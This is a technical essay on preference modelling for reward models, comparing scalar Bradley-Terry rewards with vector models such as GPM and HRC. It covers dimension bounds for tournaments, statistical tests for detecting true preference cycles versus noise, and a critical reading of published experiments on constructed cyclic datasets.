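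A version of the second claim is still true. No fixed number of dimensions can represent the winners in every tournament, as the bounds below show. So for any given number of dimensions, there is a smallest tournament that doesn't fit. Reversing the results of every response that beats some chosen response R makes R beat everything, and the tournament still doesn't fit. Without R, it has one response fewer, so it fits. The model can therefore represent the remaining responses, but not with a dominant response added. They must contain a cycle, because adding a dominant response to a ranking just gives a longer ranking.

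HRC's scalar reward replaces GPM's extra block and, like that block, adds two to the highest possible rank. HRC with one block and GPM with two can therefore both represent a three-cycle and a dominant response. HRC may be easier to train to this solution because its architecture already contains a reward.

### Bounds for larger sets of responses

Zhang and colleagues prove that GPM can reproduce any preference scores among n responses with 2n coordinates per response. The coordinates are divided into n blocks of two, one block for each response. In block $l$, the first coordinate is 1 for response $l$ and 0 for the others, and each response's second coordinate is half of response $l$'s score against that response. When two responses are compared, only their own blocks contribute, and each supplies half the score.

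This uses about twice as many coordinates as necessary. Their second theorem states that n are enough when n is even. When n is odd, the rank of a skew-symmetric matrix is at most n − 1, so n − 1 are enough if the vectors can have any length. The second theorem's proof also deals with the unit-length constraint, though Zhang and colleagues do not present it that way. It factors the score matrix as

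$$S = U \Lambda U^{\top},$$

where $U$ is an orthogonal matrix and $\Lambda$ contains the scales. The rows of an orthogonal matrix have length 1, so they can serve directly as GPM's vectors. A unit-length GPM with n coordinates can therefore fit any scores among an even number n of responses to one prompt. For an odd number, we can add an imaginary response that ties with all the others, which brings the total to n + 1 coordinates.

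Fitting the winners alone takes fewer dimensions when there are six or more responses. For six, the counterpart of Q is a sum of 15 products, one for each way of dividing the responses into three pairs, and the rank is below six when the sum is zero. The six products that pair each of A, B and C with one of D, E and F are the terms of a three-by-three determinant, three with a plus sign and three with a minus. The three plus terms together use each of the nine scores between A, B, C and D, E, F once, and so do the three minus terms. The product of the plus terms therefore equals the product of the minus terms in size but has the opposite sign, so the six terms cannot all have the same sign.

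We can now make the sum positive by choosing large margins for the pairs in a positive term, or negative by doing the same for a negative term. If we move gradually from one set of margins to the other without changing any winner, the sum passes through zero. At that point the rank is at most four, so four dimensions can always predict the winners among six responses. Adding a fixed pair to each product extends the argument to eight responses, which need at most six dimensions. In general, n − 2 dimensions are enough to predict the winners when n is even and at least six.

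For a particular tournament, Rajkumar and colleagues give an upper bound that can be much lower. It is calculated by putting the responses in any order and counting those that beat at least one response placed above them. Two dimensions for the order, plus two for each response counted, are enough to predict every winner. Suppose five responses form a ranking, and a sixth beats the first, third and fifth but loses to the second and fourth. If the sixth is placed at the bottom, only it beats a response above it, so four dimensions are enough. If it is placed at the top, the order contradicts two results instead of three, but two responses now beat one above them, so the bound rises to six. The order that contradicts the fewest results therefore doesn't always give the lowest bound. Reversing all the results of some responses before ordering them can lower the bound further.

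Lower bounds are harder to find, and Rajkumar and colleagues know of no test for four or more dimensions like the one for two. They prove that four dimensions cannot represent a certain tournament of 12 responses. One response beats all the others, and the other 11 form a doubly regular tournament, in which each response beats the same number of others and the number of responses that both members of a pair beat is the same for every pair. An appendix describes a similar elimination of cases for ten responses. Rajkumar and colleagues suspect that the smallest tournament four dimensions cannot represent has eight responses, with one that beats all the others and seven that form a doubly regular tournament, but they could not prove it.

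For large n, they prove that some tournaments need at least about $\sqrt{n}$ dimensions. The number needed in the worst case grows in proportion to n. They derive this from a conjecture of theirs about doubly regular tournaments, but it can be proved without the conjecture. We can divide the responses into two equal halves and make a table of the results between them, with a plus for each win by the first half and a minus for each loss. The sign rank of this table is the smallest rank of any matrix with the same signs, and a model that predicts all the winners needs at least that many dimensions. Alon, Frankl and Rödl showed by a counting argument in 1985 that the sign rank of some square tables grows in proportion to their number of rows. Since the results between the halves can form any square table of signs, the dimension needed for the worst tournament must also grow in proportion to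 n.

Counting tournaments directly gives a rough constant. With d coordinates per response, the scores are quadratic polynomials in nd variables. A theorem by Warren on the signs of polynomials then limits the number of tournaments that d dimensions can represent to

$$\left(\frac{4e\,(n-1)}{d}\right)^{nd}.$$

A set of $n$ responses has $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible tournaments, and to represent every one of them, $d$ must be at least about $0.068(n - 1)$. For 1,000 responses that is about 70 dimensions, compared with 32 from the square-root bound. Below about 200 responses the square-root bound is stronger, but it rules out four dimensions only when there are more than 16 responses.

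A table of signs can have a high sign rank even when its VC dimension, another measure of complexity, is low. The VC dimension is the largest number of columns in which the rows show every combination of signs. Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) recall in *Sign rank versus VC dimension* that a table with a VC dimension of one has a sign rank of at most three. With a VC dimension of two, the sign rank can grow without limit as the table gets larger.

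### Two, four or eight responses per prompt

These results set an upper limit on how many dimensions are needed to fit preferences among the responses to one prompt. The figures below are for the worst case, and real preferences may need far fewer dimensions.

| Responses per prompt | Dimensions for the winners | Dimensions for the probabilities | The same, with unit-length vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
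| 2 | 2, or a scalar reward | 2, or a scalar reward | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 or 6 | 8 | 8 |

The entry for the winners among eight responses is uncertain because nobody has shown whether some tournament of eight needs six dimensions. It is at least four, since four of the eight may form the obstacle.

With two responses per prompt, a scalar reward can fit any single win probability exactly, so no prompt by itself can require a vector. With four responses, giving a GPM more than four coordinates doesn't let it represent any more preference patterns for any one prompt. With eight responses, the same is true beyond eight coordinates.

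A trained model may still use more coordinates than any single prompt requires, because it has one head for all prompts. Suppose each prompt has two responses, and each response is in one of four styles, A, B, C or D. Across the dataset, annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and they prefer D to all three. A scalar reward could fit any one of these prompts, but if the language model's features reflect only the style of a response, the head must give each style the same vector for every prompt. It then needs four coordinates to predict every winner, just as it would for four responses to one prompt with the same preferences. GPM's scales do not help a model with two coordinates, because a scale cannot be negative and so cannot reverse a preference.

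Extra coordinates can be useful even when the preferences contain no cycles. Suppose some prompts call for short answers and others for long ones, and the features reflect only length. A GPM could use one block in which shorter responses win and another in which longer responses win, with the scales selecting the right block for each prompt. It would have four coordinates, even though the preferences for each prompt form a ranking.

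The language model could avoid the extra coordinates in both examples if its features also depended on the prompt. In the second example, it only has to identify which length the prompt calls for, and a scalar reward is then enough. In the first, it would have to predict from the prompt which two styles will be compared. It could memorise this for the training prompts, but it would again need four coordinates for a new prompt that could come with any two styles.

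## Checking whether the judgements contain real cycles

The bounds on the dimension assume we know the preferences exactly. But a developer has only a sample of judgements, and annotators who follow a scalar reward still produce cycles by chance. Before adding dimensions, the developer should check whether the dataset can contain a cycle and, if so, whether it contains more cycles than noise would produce.

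### What the common datasets can reveal

A cycle within a prompt needs at least three responses and a judgement on each of the three pairs, so a dataset with one pair per prompt cannot reveal a cycle.

Datasets with more responses often derive their preferences from scores, which creates a different problem. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each response instead of comparing pairs. Pairs made from the overall ratings follow the order of those ratings, so they cannot form a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences on 300,000 questions, more than four per question. Two of its three sources have only about 53,000 judgements between them, so at least 95 per cent of the preferences come from the third, SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts. In SHP-2, one comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a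 higher score. A cycle would require every comment in it to have a higher score than the next, which is impossible.

| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Source of the preferences | Can it show a cycle within a prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork preference pairs | usually 2 | several datasets, filtered | no |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | one user's vote | no |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | GPT-4's ratings | not if one overall rating determines the pairs |
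| SHP-2 | varies | scores and posting times | no |
| MT-Bench | 6 | experts' votes on pairs | yes, but with few votes per pair |

MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each. Six models answered them, which gives 15 pairs of answers per turn and 2,400 in total. Experts cast about 3,300 votes, an average of 1.4 per pair. Newer datasets have more judgements of each item. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) released 31,250 human annotations. It collected 25 ratings per rated response and also had several annotators compare pairs of responses to the same query. These comparisons can reveal a cycle if the pairs form a loop.

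Filtering can remove cycles before anyone looks for them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that corrects or down-weights judgements when they form cycles that contradict a trusted reward model. *ELSPR* (2025) uses tournaments to find inconsistent preferences in the training data for language-model judges and aims to reduce them. A low rate of cycles in such data may reflect the filtering rather than how consistent the annotators were.

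When each prompt has only one pair, a developer can still group the responses by the model that wrote them and look for cycles among the models. However, the models can form a cycle even if the responses to each individual prompt do not. Suppose the three rankings in the voting example each hold on a third of the prompts, with A, B and C now standing for models. The models' overall win rates then form a cycle, but a scalar reward can fit every prompt. Cycles on individual prompts can also cancel out. If half the prompts have a cycle in one direction and half have the same cycle in the other, every overall win rate is 50 per cent.

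### How often noise produces a cycle

Let p, q and r be the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If annotators judge each pair once, independently, the results form a cycle with probability

$$pqr + (1-p)(1-q)(1-r).$$

The two terms are the two directions a cycle can take.

| True preferences | p, q, r | Share of triples that come out cyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, rewards log 2 apart | 2/3, 2/3, 1/5 | 17.8% |
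| Coin flips | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 25% |
| Groups of 60, 20 and 20 per cent | 4/5, 4/5, 2/5 | 28% |
| Two-thirds cycle | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 33.3% |

A triple with truly cyclic preferences is thus less than twice as likely to produce cyclic judgements as a triple whose preferences follow a scalar reward. If four responses have rewards spaced log 2 apart and annotators judge each of the six pairs once, 41 per cent of prompts will contain at least one cyclic triple.

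Human judgements are noisy enough to produce cycles even when the underlying preferences are transitive. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better. A person who picks their preferred response 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, would agree with themselves 68 per cent of the time. If that person has a fixed ranking of three responses and the same 20 per cent chance of error on every pair, their judgements will form a cycle 16 per cent of the time.

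To tell a cyclic rate $p_1$ from a noise rate $p_0$, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of success, we need about this many triples:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2.$$

If the triples are either all two-thirds cycles or all Bradley-Terry with steps of log 2, 44 triples are enough to tell which. If only one triple in ten is a two-thirds cycle and the rest follow Bradley-Terry, we expect 19.3 per cent of triples to give cyclic judgements instead of 17.8 per cent, and we need about 3,800 triples to detect the difference.

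Even 3,800 triples are enough only if we know the noise rate. If the better of two neighbouring responses wins 64.5 per cent of the time instead of 66.7, 19.3 per cent of triples will be cyclic under Bradley-Terry, without any true cycles. Overestimating the win rate by about two percentage points can therefore make noise look like a true cycle in one triple in ten.

One way around this is to compare the rate with 25 per cent, the most that any Bradley-Terry model allows. The ratio between the probabilities of the two cycle directions is the exponential of the cycle sum, which is zero under Bradley-Terry, so the two directions are equally likely. The product of their probabilities is p(1 − p)q(1 − q)r(1 − r), which is at most 1/64, so each probability is at most 1/8 and together they are at most 1/4. This test needs about 180 triples if all of them are two-thirds cycles. It cannot detect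 the mixture with one true cycle in ten, because that mixture's rate is below 25 per cent.

The other method is to collect two independent judgements of every pair and look at the triples that are cyclic both times. Under Bradley-Terry, the two cycles point in the same direction half the time, whatever the rewards are. For a two-thirds cycle, they agree 80 per cent of the time. If one triple in ten is a true cycle, this method needs about 5,400 triples, or 32,000 judgements, compared with 11,400 when we know the noise rate.

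A developer can also concentrate the judgements on a single triple. If each item in the cycle is preferred to the next two-thirds of the time, about 25 judgements per pair are enough to show that the cycle sum is not zero. Showing that the majority preferences form a cycle takes more than 80 per pair, because each of the three majorities must be significant.

All of these calculations assume independent judgements, so the result depends on who judges each pair. In the three-group majority cycle, no triples are cyclic if the same person judges all three pairs, but a third are if a different, randomly chosen person judges each pair. Counting cycles within annotators measures individual inconsistency, so it can miss cycles in the pooled preferences that the reward model fits.

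Presentation order can also create a false cycle. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, but two-thirds of the time annotators pick whichever response comes first. If the interface always shows A before B, B before C and C before A, the data will match the two-thirds cycle exactly, and more judgements will only make the cycle look more certain. Randomising the order within each pair prevents this.

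### Counting cyclic triples

Kendall and Babington Smith published the oldest test of this kind in 1940. It applies to a fully compared set, meaning responses to one prompt with a judgement on every pair. If response i wins $w_i$ of its comparisons, the number of cyclic triples among n responses is

$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}.$$

The formula works because every triple without a cycle has exactly one response that beats the other two. For four responses with 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, d is 4 − 2 = 2.

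The coefficient of consistency is 1 − d/d_max, where d_max, the largest possible value of d, is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. The coefficient is 1 when the judgements form a ranking. If every judgement is a coin flip, d averages a quarter of the number of triples. For eight responses, that is 14 cyclic triples out of 56, with a standard deviation of 3.2.

The test checks whether a judge is more consistent than coin flips. It helps find careless annotators, but a judge can pass even when no scalar reward predicts all the winners. For example, if eight responses form a ranking except for one cycle among three neighbours, d is 1 and the coefficient is 0.95, so the judge passes easily. To test for real cycles, the developer should compare d with its distribution under a fitted Bradley-Terry model, which is easy to simulate.

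### Splitting the preference scores into a ranking and a cyclic part

Counting triples does not take the margins into account. When annotators have judged each pair several times, the developer can estimate the preference scores and split them into reward differences and a cyclic remainder, as in the earlier example with groups of 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Jiang and colleagues extend this to sets in which some pairs are missing. They choose the rewards that minimise the squared errors in the scores, weighted by the number of judgements of each pair. They then split the remainder into inconsistencies around loops of three and those that appear only around longer loops.

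A large cyclic part, like a non-zero cycle sum, does not prove that there is a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) gives an example with three items whose rewards are α apart. The cyclic part adds β to the score of each item against the next, and of the last against the first. The preferences form a cycle only if β is greater than 2α, the gap between the top and bottom rewards. In the 60-20-20 example, which has no cycle, the cyclic part accounts for 47 per cent of the sum of the squared scores.

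Noise also inflates the cyclic part. A fully compared set of K responses has K(K − 1)/2 scores, but the rewards can fit only K − 1 independent errors. If the errors in all the scores are equally large, a fraction (K − 2)/K of the squared error ends up in the cyclic part. That is half for four responses and three-quarters for eight. So if 75 per cent of the squared scores among eight responses are cyclic, the scores may be pure noise.

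Unanimous judgements are also a problem because they imply infinite log-odds. The usual correction adds half a judgement to each side, but this pulls large log-odds towards zero more than small ones. Suppose A beats B and B beats C nine times out of ten, and A beats C ten times out of ten. This is close to what Bradley-Terry predicts, since odds of nine to one on each step imply 81 to one for A over C. After the correction, the log-odds are 1.85, 1.85 and 3.04, so the cycle sum is 0.65 when Bradley-Terry implies zero. Averaging over more prompts does not remove this error, but fitting the model directly to the judgements avoids it.

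### Testing the fit of Bradley-Terry

A goodness-of-fit test compares the observed number of wins with the number the fitted model predicts. A common statistic is

$$G^2 = 2\sum \text{observed} \times \log\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{predicted}},$$

where the sum includes the wins and losses of every pair. With enough judgements per pair, and if Bradley-Terry is correct, G² follows a chi-squared distribution. The degrees of freedom are the number of compared pairs minus the number of responses plus one, as long as the comparisons link all the responses. That is one for three responses and ten for six.

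Suppose annotators judge each of the three pairs in a two-thirds cycle 30 times, and each response beats the next 20 times and loses 10. The fitted model predicts 15 wins each way, so G² is 10.2, with a p-value of 0.001. G² equals twice the number of judgements, 90, times the gap of 0.057 nats between the best scalar reward and the true probabilities.

Rejecting Bradley-Terry does not establish a cycle. With 30 judgements per pair that match the 60-20-20 example, G² is 11.1, higher than for the two-thirds cycle, even though a ranking predicts all three winners. The test shows only that a scalar reward fits the probabilities poorly. To show that a scalar reward must get at least one winner wrong, the developer has to test the majorities themselves.

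With one judgement per pair, the test fails. If the three results form a ranking, Bradley-Terry can fit them as closely as we like by moving the rewards further apart. If they form a cycle, it gives all three responses the same reward. We can't tell from either fit how noisy the judgements are. With a few judgements per pair, the developer can add up G² over many prompts, but should simulate its distribution rather than rely on the chi-squared approximation.

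*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) derives tests for judgements on a numerical scale, such as how much better one response is than another. The tests use the squared errors that remain after fitting the rewards. In simulations, they detect cyclic patterns in small sets much more often than Kendall and Babington Smith's test. The paper also proves that they cannot detect anything if the comparisons contain no loop, because the rewards then fit perfectly. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) finds that testing Bradley-Terry is possible under similar conditions to estimating its rewards, so testing the model need not take much more data than fitting it.

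A poor fit can also come from the logistic link, but *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes a pattern that no increasing link can fit. In its example, buyers compare four cars, A, B, C and D. If two cars differ in fuel economy by at least 10 kilometres per litre, buyers choose the more economical one. Otherwise comfort determines the odds. A beats B with probability 6/8, C beats D with 5/8, A beats C with 7/8, and B always beats D. If each car had a single score, the first two probabilities would mean that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D. The gap between A and C would then be larger than the gap between B and D, so A would beat C more often than B beats D. Instead, B beats D more often, even though buyers rank the cars A, B, C, D.

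### Cycles in individual people's choices

The best-known evidence of cycles in individuals is Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). In one experiment, he used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected people to overlook small differences in the chance of winning and pick the larger prize, but to pick the better chance when comparing the two extremes. He screened 18 students in a preliminary session and selected eight who showed this tendency. Each of the eight then judged every pair 20 times, and Tversky reported significant cycles for most of them. Because he had selected them for this tendency, the result is weak evidence of how common such cycles are.

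Later statisticians disputed even this result. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a corrected test and found a significant violation for only one of the eight. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that the usual test addresses the wrong hypothesis. A person's preferences may vary from one occasion to the next, so their majority choices can form a cycle even if they have a consistent ranking on each occasion. If every choice comes from some ranking, the win probabilities must satisfy

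$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2,$$

because a single ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences. They reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the datasets were consistent with such mixtures of rankings.

The same inequality can show whether consistent people who disagree could have produced a cycle in pooled judgements. The two-thirds cycle exactly reaches the limit of 2. If each response beats the next 70 per cent of the time, the total is 2.1, so some individual judgements must be inconsistent.

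The experiments that Shah and colleagues cite suggest a weaker failure of scalar models than cycles would. Several found that scalar models with a fixed link fit human choices poorly, but one of these, by Ballinger and Wilcox, also found that strong stochastic transitivity usually held. Under this condition, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. This rules out cycles.

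There is much less evidence about human judgements of language model responses, because few datasets contain repeated judgements around a loop. The nearest comparison in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses human answers about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models divides these answers into components of 59, 26 and 15 per cent. The largest component's ranking mostly favours children and pregnant women, and the next favours doctors and executives over them. If everyone followed their component's ranking without error, the largest component would decide every majority, so there would be no cycle.

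### How likely majority cycles are in theory

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With n responses and at least three annotators, each of whom has a complete ranking, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

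for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but the theorem keeps the number of annotators fixed. Adding annotators has a much smaller effect when there are three responses and every ranking is equally likely. The probability of a cycle is 5.6 per cent with three annotators and approaches 8.8 per cent as their number grows.

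The theorem covers two models of how annotators choose their rankings. In one, all rankings are equally likely. In the other, called the Luce model, each response has a positive weight within fixed bounds. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next response from those that remain in the same way, and so on. Under this model, a randomly chosen annotator prefers response i to response j with probability

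$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j},$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the weights. This is exactly Bradley-Terry with the logarithm of the weight as the reward.

A scalar reward therefore fits the whole population perfectly in both models. The cycles in the theorem exist only in the majority votes of a small panel. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, the probability of a cycle falls to zero as we add annotators. The theorem is therefore not evidence that preferences in the population are cyclic, but it is a good reason not to treat a small panel's majority vote as the truth when there are many responses.

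Liu and colleagues also simulate populations that rank three responses, with every division of people among the six possible rankings equally likely. About 6 per cent of these populations have a majority cycle. These cycles are real, but the percentage depends on how people are assumed to divide. Cycles would be rarer in populations that mostly agree on the best response.

### Cycles in the judgements of language models

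Language models now label much of the preference data, and researchers have measured their inconsistency more directly. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked two older OpenAI models to compare responses to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. They ran every comparison twice in each order and averaged the results. For each of four sets of three chat models, they then looked for instructions on which the judge's preferences among the three responses were not transitive.

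| Responses compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Large gaps in quality between all three models | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best model far ahead, other two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Worst model far behind, other two similar | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rates were close to the 25 per cent that coin flips would give, and they hardly changed with the gap in quality between the responses. The order of the responses affected its preferences on more than 96 per cent of the instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent, and its cycles were most common when the responses were similar in quality. Some of its cycles occurred on instructions where the order never changed its preference, so position bias cannot explain all of them.

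The judging procedure also affects how often preferences are non-transitive. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders reduced the number of non-transitive cases by 17 to 44 per cent compared with using one random order. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more non-transitive preferences. Allowing ties also produced more of them.

These inconsistencies mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's overall preferences among 20 models contained no cycle, although the margins did not quite fit a scalar score. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's responses won 50 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus's. Bradley-Terry then predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's responses would win 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus's, but they won 72 per cent. If these rates came from independent votes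 on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the cycle sum would be only about 1.5 standard errors from zero.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests seven more recent open-weight models. Each model repeatedly compared items within four sets of 50: jokes, people in the self-driving car dilemmas, US cities by population and isotopes by half-life. The test measures how far the win probabilities fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. To see how much of that shortfall could come from noise, the researchers fit the win probability as an increasing function of the difference between two items' average win rates, then simulate new judgements from the fit. Because the function can have any increasing shape, the test does not depend on the logistic link. But it assumes that average win rates can stand in for the underlying scores, which the paper justifies only when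 the scores are close together.

On all four tasks, all seven models violated strong stochastic transitivity more than the simulations predicted, even with the prompt and the order of presentation held fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. These numbers are average shortfalls in win probability, not rates of cycles. The 60-20-20 example has a shortfall of 0.2, since A beats C 60 per cent of the time instead of at least 80, but it contains no cycle.

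Some of the violations are plainly mistakes, because city populations have a correct order. When DeepSeek-R1 14B is the judge, 5.7 per cent of all triples violate the condition, compared with 13.8 per cent of those that include Denver. The fitted mixture places Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. A vector reward model trained on such labels could fit them better than a scalar one by learning the judge's errors.

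## Training models of different dimension on constructed cycles

Cycles are hard to tell from noise in real judgements, so two groups of researchers trained vector models on cycles they constructed themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on cycles of three responses, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compares GPM with HRC on a cycle plus a dominant response. Both used responses from UltraFeedback.

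### Making a cycle out of consistent ratings

Each UltraFeedback prompt has four responses, which GPT-4 rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Ratings on a single criterion can't form a cycle, so Zhang and colleagues switched criteria from pair to pair. In their example, they labelled A the winner over B because it had a higher honesty rating, B over C because it had a higher helpfulness rating, and C over A because it had a higher honesty rating. Honesty alone would rank the responses C, A, B, so the cycle appears only because helpfulness decides between B and C.

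Zhang and colleagues made four datasets of 216 to 363 instances. Each dataset leaves out one of the four criteria. GPT-4 gave the ratings and the researchers chose which rating decided each pair, although they call the labels human-provided preferences. The datasets are therefore not evidence that anyone's preferences are cyclic.

An appendix argues that cycles can also occur without a change of criteria, and gives examples from UltraFeedback. In one, a response about the history of the Mississippi Arts Center is rated 2 for instruction following, 5 for honesty, 3 for truthfulness and 4 for helpfulness. But adding up the ratings gives a ranking, as it does with several reward heads, so a cycle would require a rule that compares responses pair by pair.

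Switching criteria can also make the labels ambiguous. Suppose honesty ranks three responses A, B, C, helpfulness ranks them B, C, A, and truthfulness ranks them C, A, B. A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on truthfulness. But B also beats A on helpfulness, A beats C on honesty, and C beats B on truthfulness, which gives the same cycle in reverse. The responses don't determine which direction is correct unless the builder always uses the criteria in the same order around the cycle.

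### What GPM's perfect score shows

Zhang and colleagues trained both models from Gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google. They made 50 passes over each dataset, with a batch size of one and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

| Criterion left out | GPM accuracy | Bradley-Terry accuracy | Cycles on which Bradley-Terry gets two of three pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 100% | 62.4% | 87% |
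| Honesty | 100% | 61.6% | 85% |
| Truthfulness | 100% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Helpfulness | 100% | 62.9% | 89% |

The last column follows from the Bradley-Terry accuracy if every cycle has three responses and the model never gives two of them the same reward, because the model then gets either one or two pairs right in each cycle.

The published settings for these runs don't include GPM's embedding dimension. In the RewardBench experiments, Zhang and colleagues used two, four, six and eight dimensions. Two are enough for any cycle of three responses, so a perfect score on the cycles would not show that more are needed. The cycle runs compare a scalar reward with a vector, but they don't show how long the vector should be.

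The appendix also doesn't give the size of a test set or explain how the researchers separated it from the training data. This matters because a network with about two billion parameters can memorise a few hundred labels in 50 passes. The researchers would have to hold out whole prompts, because if they held out only some of the pairs, the same responses could still appear in training.

To score 100 per cent on new prompts, GPM would have to reproduce the order of GPT-4's ratings without error and identify which criterion decides each pair. That seems unlikely after training on a few hundred examples. The safest conclusion is that GPM can represent these cycles and that ordinary training can find suitable vectors. The finding about training is still useful because a proof that the vectors exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

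### Whether a scalar reward does no better than guessing

According to the abstract, any Bradley-Terry model behaves like a random guess on cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues' project page describes the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy as close to random guessing, but shows only two of the four results, 62.4 and 50.0 per cent.

Only the second of these matches guessing. A strict ranking can get at most two pairs out of three right, or 66.7 per cent, and three of the four Bradley-Terry models came within about five points of that limit. If the scores cover every pair in a dataset, the standard error from guessing is at most 3.4 points, so these three models are more than three standard errors above 50 per cent.

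Random rankings also average 50 per cent, so the models at about 62 per cent must have ranked most of the cycles in a favourable direction. They may have learned a criterion that decides two of the three pairs, as honesty does in the example above. Or small differences between nearly equal rewards may have happened to favour the right pairs, and accuracy can't distinguish these explanations.

The claim about guessing is correct for the loss. The labels have no noise, so a model that fits the cycle can bring its loss close to zero. The best scalar reward gives all three items the same score, so its loss is the same as a coin flip's. A report on such an experiment should therefore give the loss as well as the accuracy.

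The ceiling of two-thirds also depends on the length of the cycles. The construction allows longer ones, and if the dataset contains only adjacent pairs, a ranking can get all but one pair in each cycle right, or 75 per cent for a cycle of four responses and 80 per cent for five.

### Adding a dominant response

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds its cycles in a similar way, using three criteria and three of the four responses to a prompt. It then adds the fourth response if it is rated above the other three on the selected criteria. Each prompt gives six labelled pairs, three within the cycle and three between the fourth response and a member of the cycle.

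The paper describes two stages of learning in GPM and HRC models trained under identical settings. Accuracy first rises from about 50 to about 75 per cent as the models identify the dominant response, then towards 100 per cent as they learn the cycle.

The plateau at 75 per cent matches the accuracy expected of a model that has learned only to prefer the dominant response. Such a model gets all three pairs containing that response right and, on average, half of the other three. The first stage of learning is probably easier because the dominant response is better on every selected criterion, so a general measure of quality is enough to identify it. To fit the cycle, a model must either learn how the researchers switched criteria or memorise the labels.

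| Model | Highest possible rank | Most pairs it can get right | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM, two coordinates | 2 | 5 of 6 | fails to capture the cycle |
| GPM, four coordinates | 4 | 6 of 6 | slower first stage and lower final accuracy than HRC |
| HRC 2+1 | 4 | 6 of 6 | faster first stage and higher final accuracy |
| HRC 4+1 | 6 | 6 of 6 | faster first stage and higher final accuracy |

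The paper gives no exact final accuracy for any of these models, so we can't tell whether HRC's advantage over the four-coordinate GPM was one percentage point or twenty. Its description of the experiment also doesn't include the number of prompts or a train-test split.

The two-coordinate GPM fails because, as described earlier, two dimensions can't represent a three-cycle together with a response that beats all its members. The model could fit the cycle but wrongly predict that the dominant response loses to one member, or it could put the dominant response first and get one pair in the cycle wrong. Either way, its accuracy is 83 per cent.

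Training fits the dominant response, D, instead of the cycle because this gives a lower loss. Suppose the model places A, B and C at the same angle and D a quarter-turn clockwise of them. With a large scale, the loss on D's three pairs is almost zero, while each pair in the cycle is a tie with a loss of 0.693, so the average is 0.347 nats. If the model instead keeps A, B and C 120 degrees apart, the unit-length constraint forces D onto the same circle, where its scores against the three always add up to zero. A larger scale then reduces the loss on the cycle but increases the total loss on D's pairs, and the lowest average the model can reach is 0.53 nats.

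Both HRC and the four-coordinate GPM can represent all six preferences, so the gap between them must come from training. HRC can put D first by raising one reward, whereas GPM has to learn a block in which A, B and C share a position and D lies to one side. This may make HRC easier to train, but GPM might catch up with more passes or a different learning rate. A fairer test would add a six-coordinate GPM, to match the rank of HRC 4+1, and repeat every run with several random seeds.

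### Planting a known rank

Both experiments use labels without noise, but real judgements are noisy. A developer who finds that four coordinates work best on real judgements needs to know whether the same procedure would have chosen four even if the true rank were different. A planted-rank test checks this by running the whole procedure on artificial preferences whose rank the developer has set.

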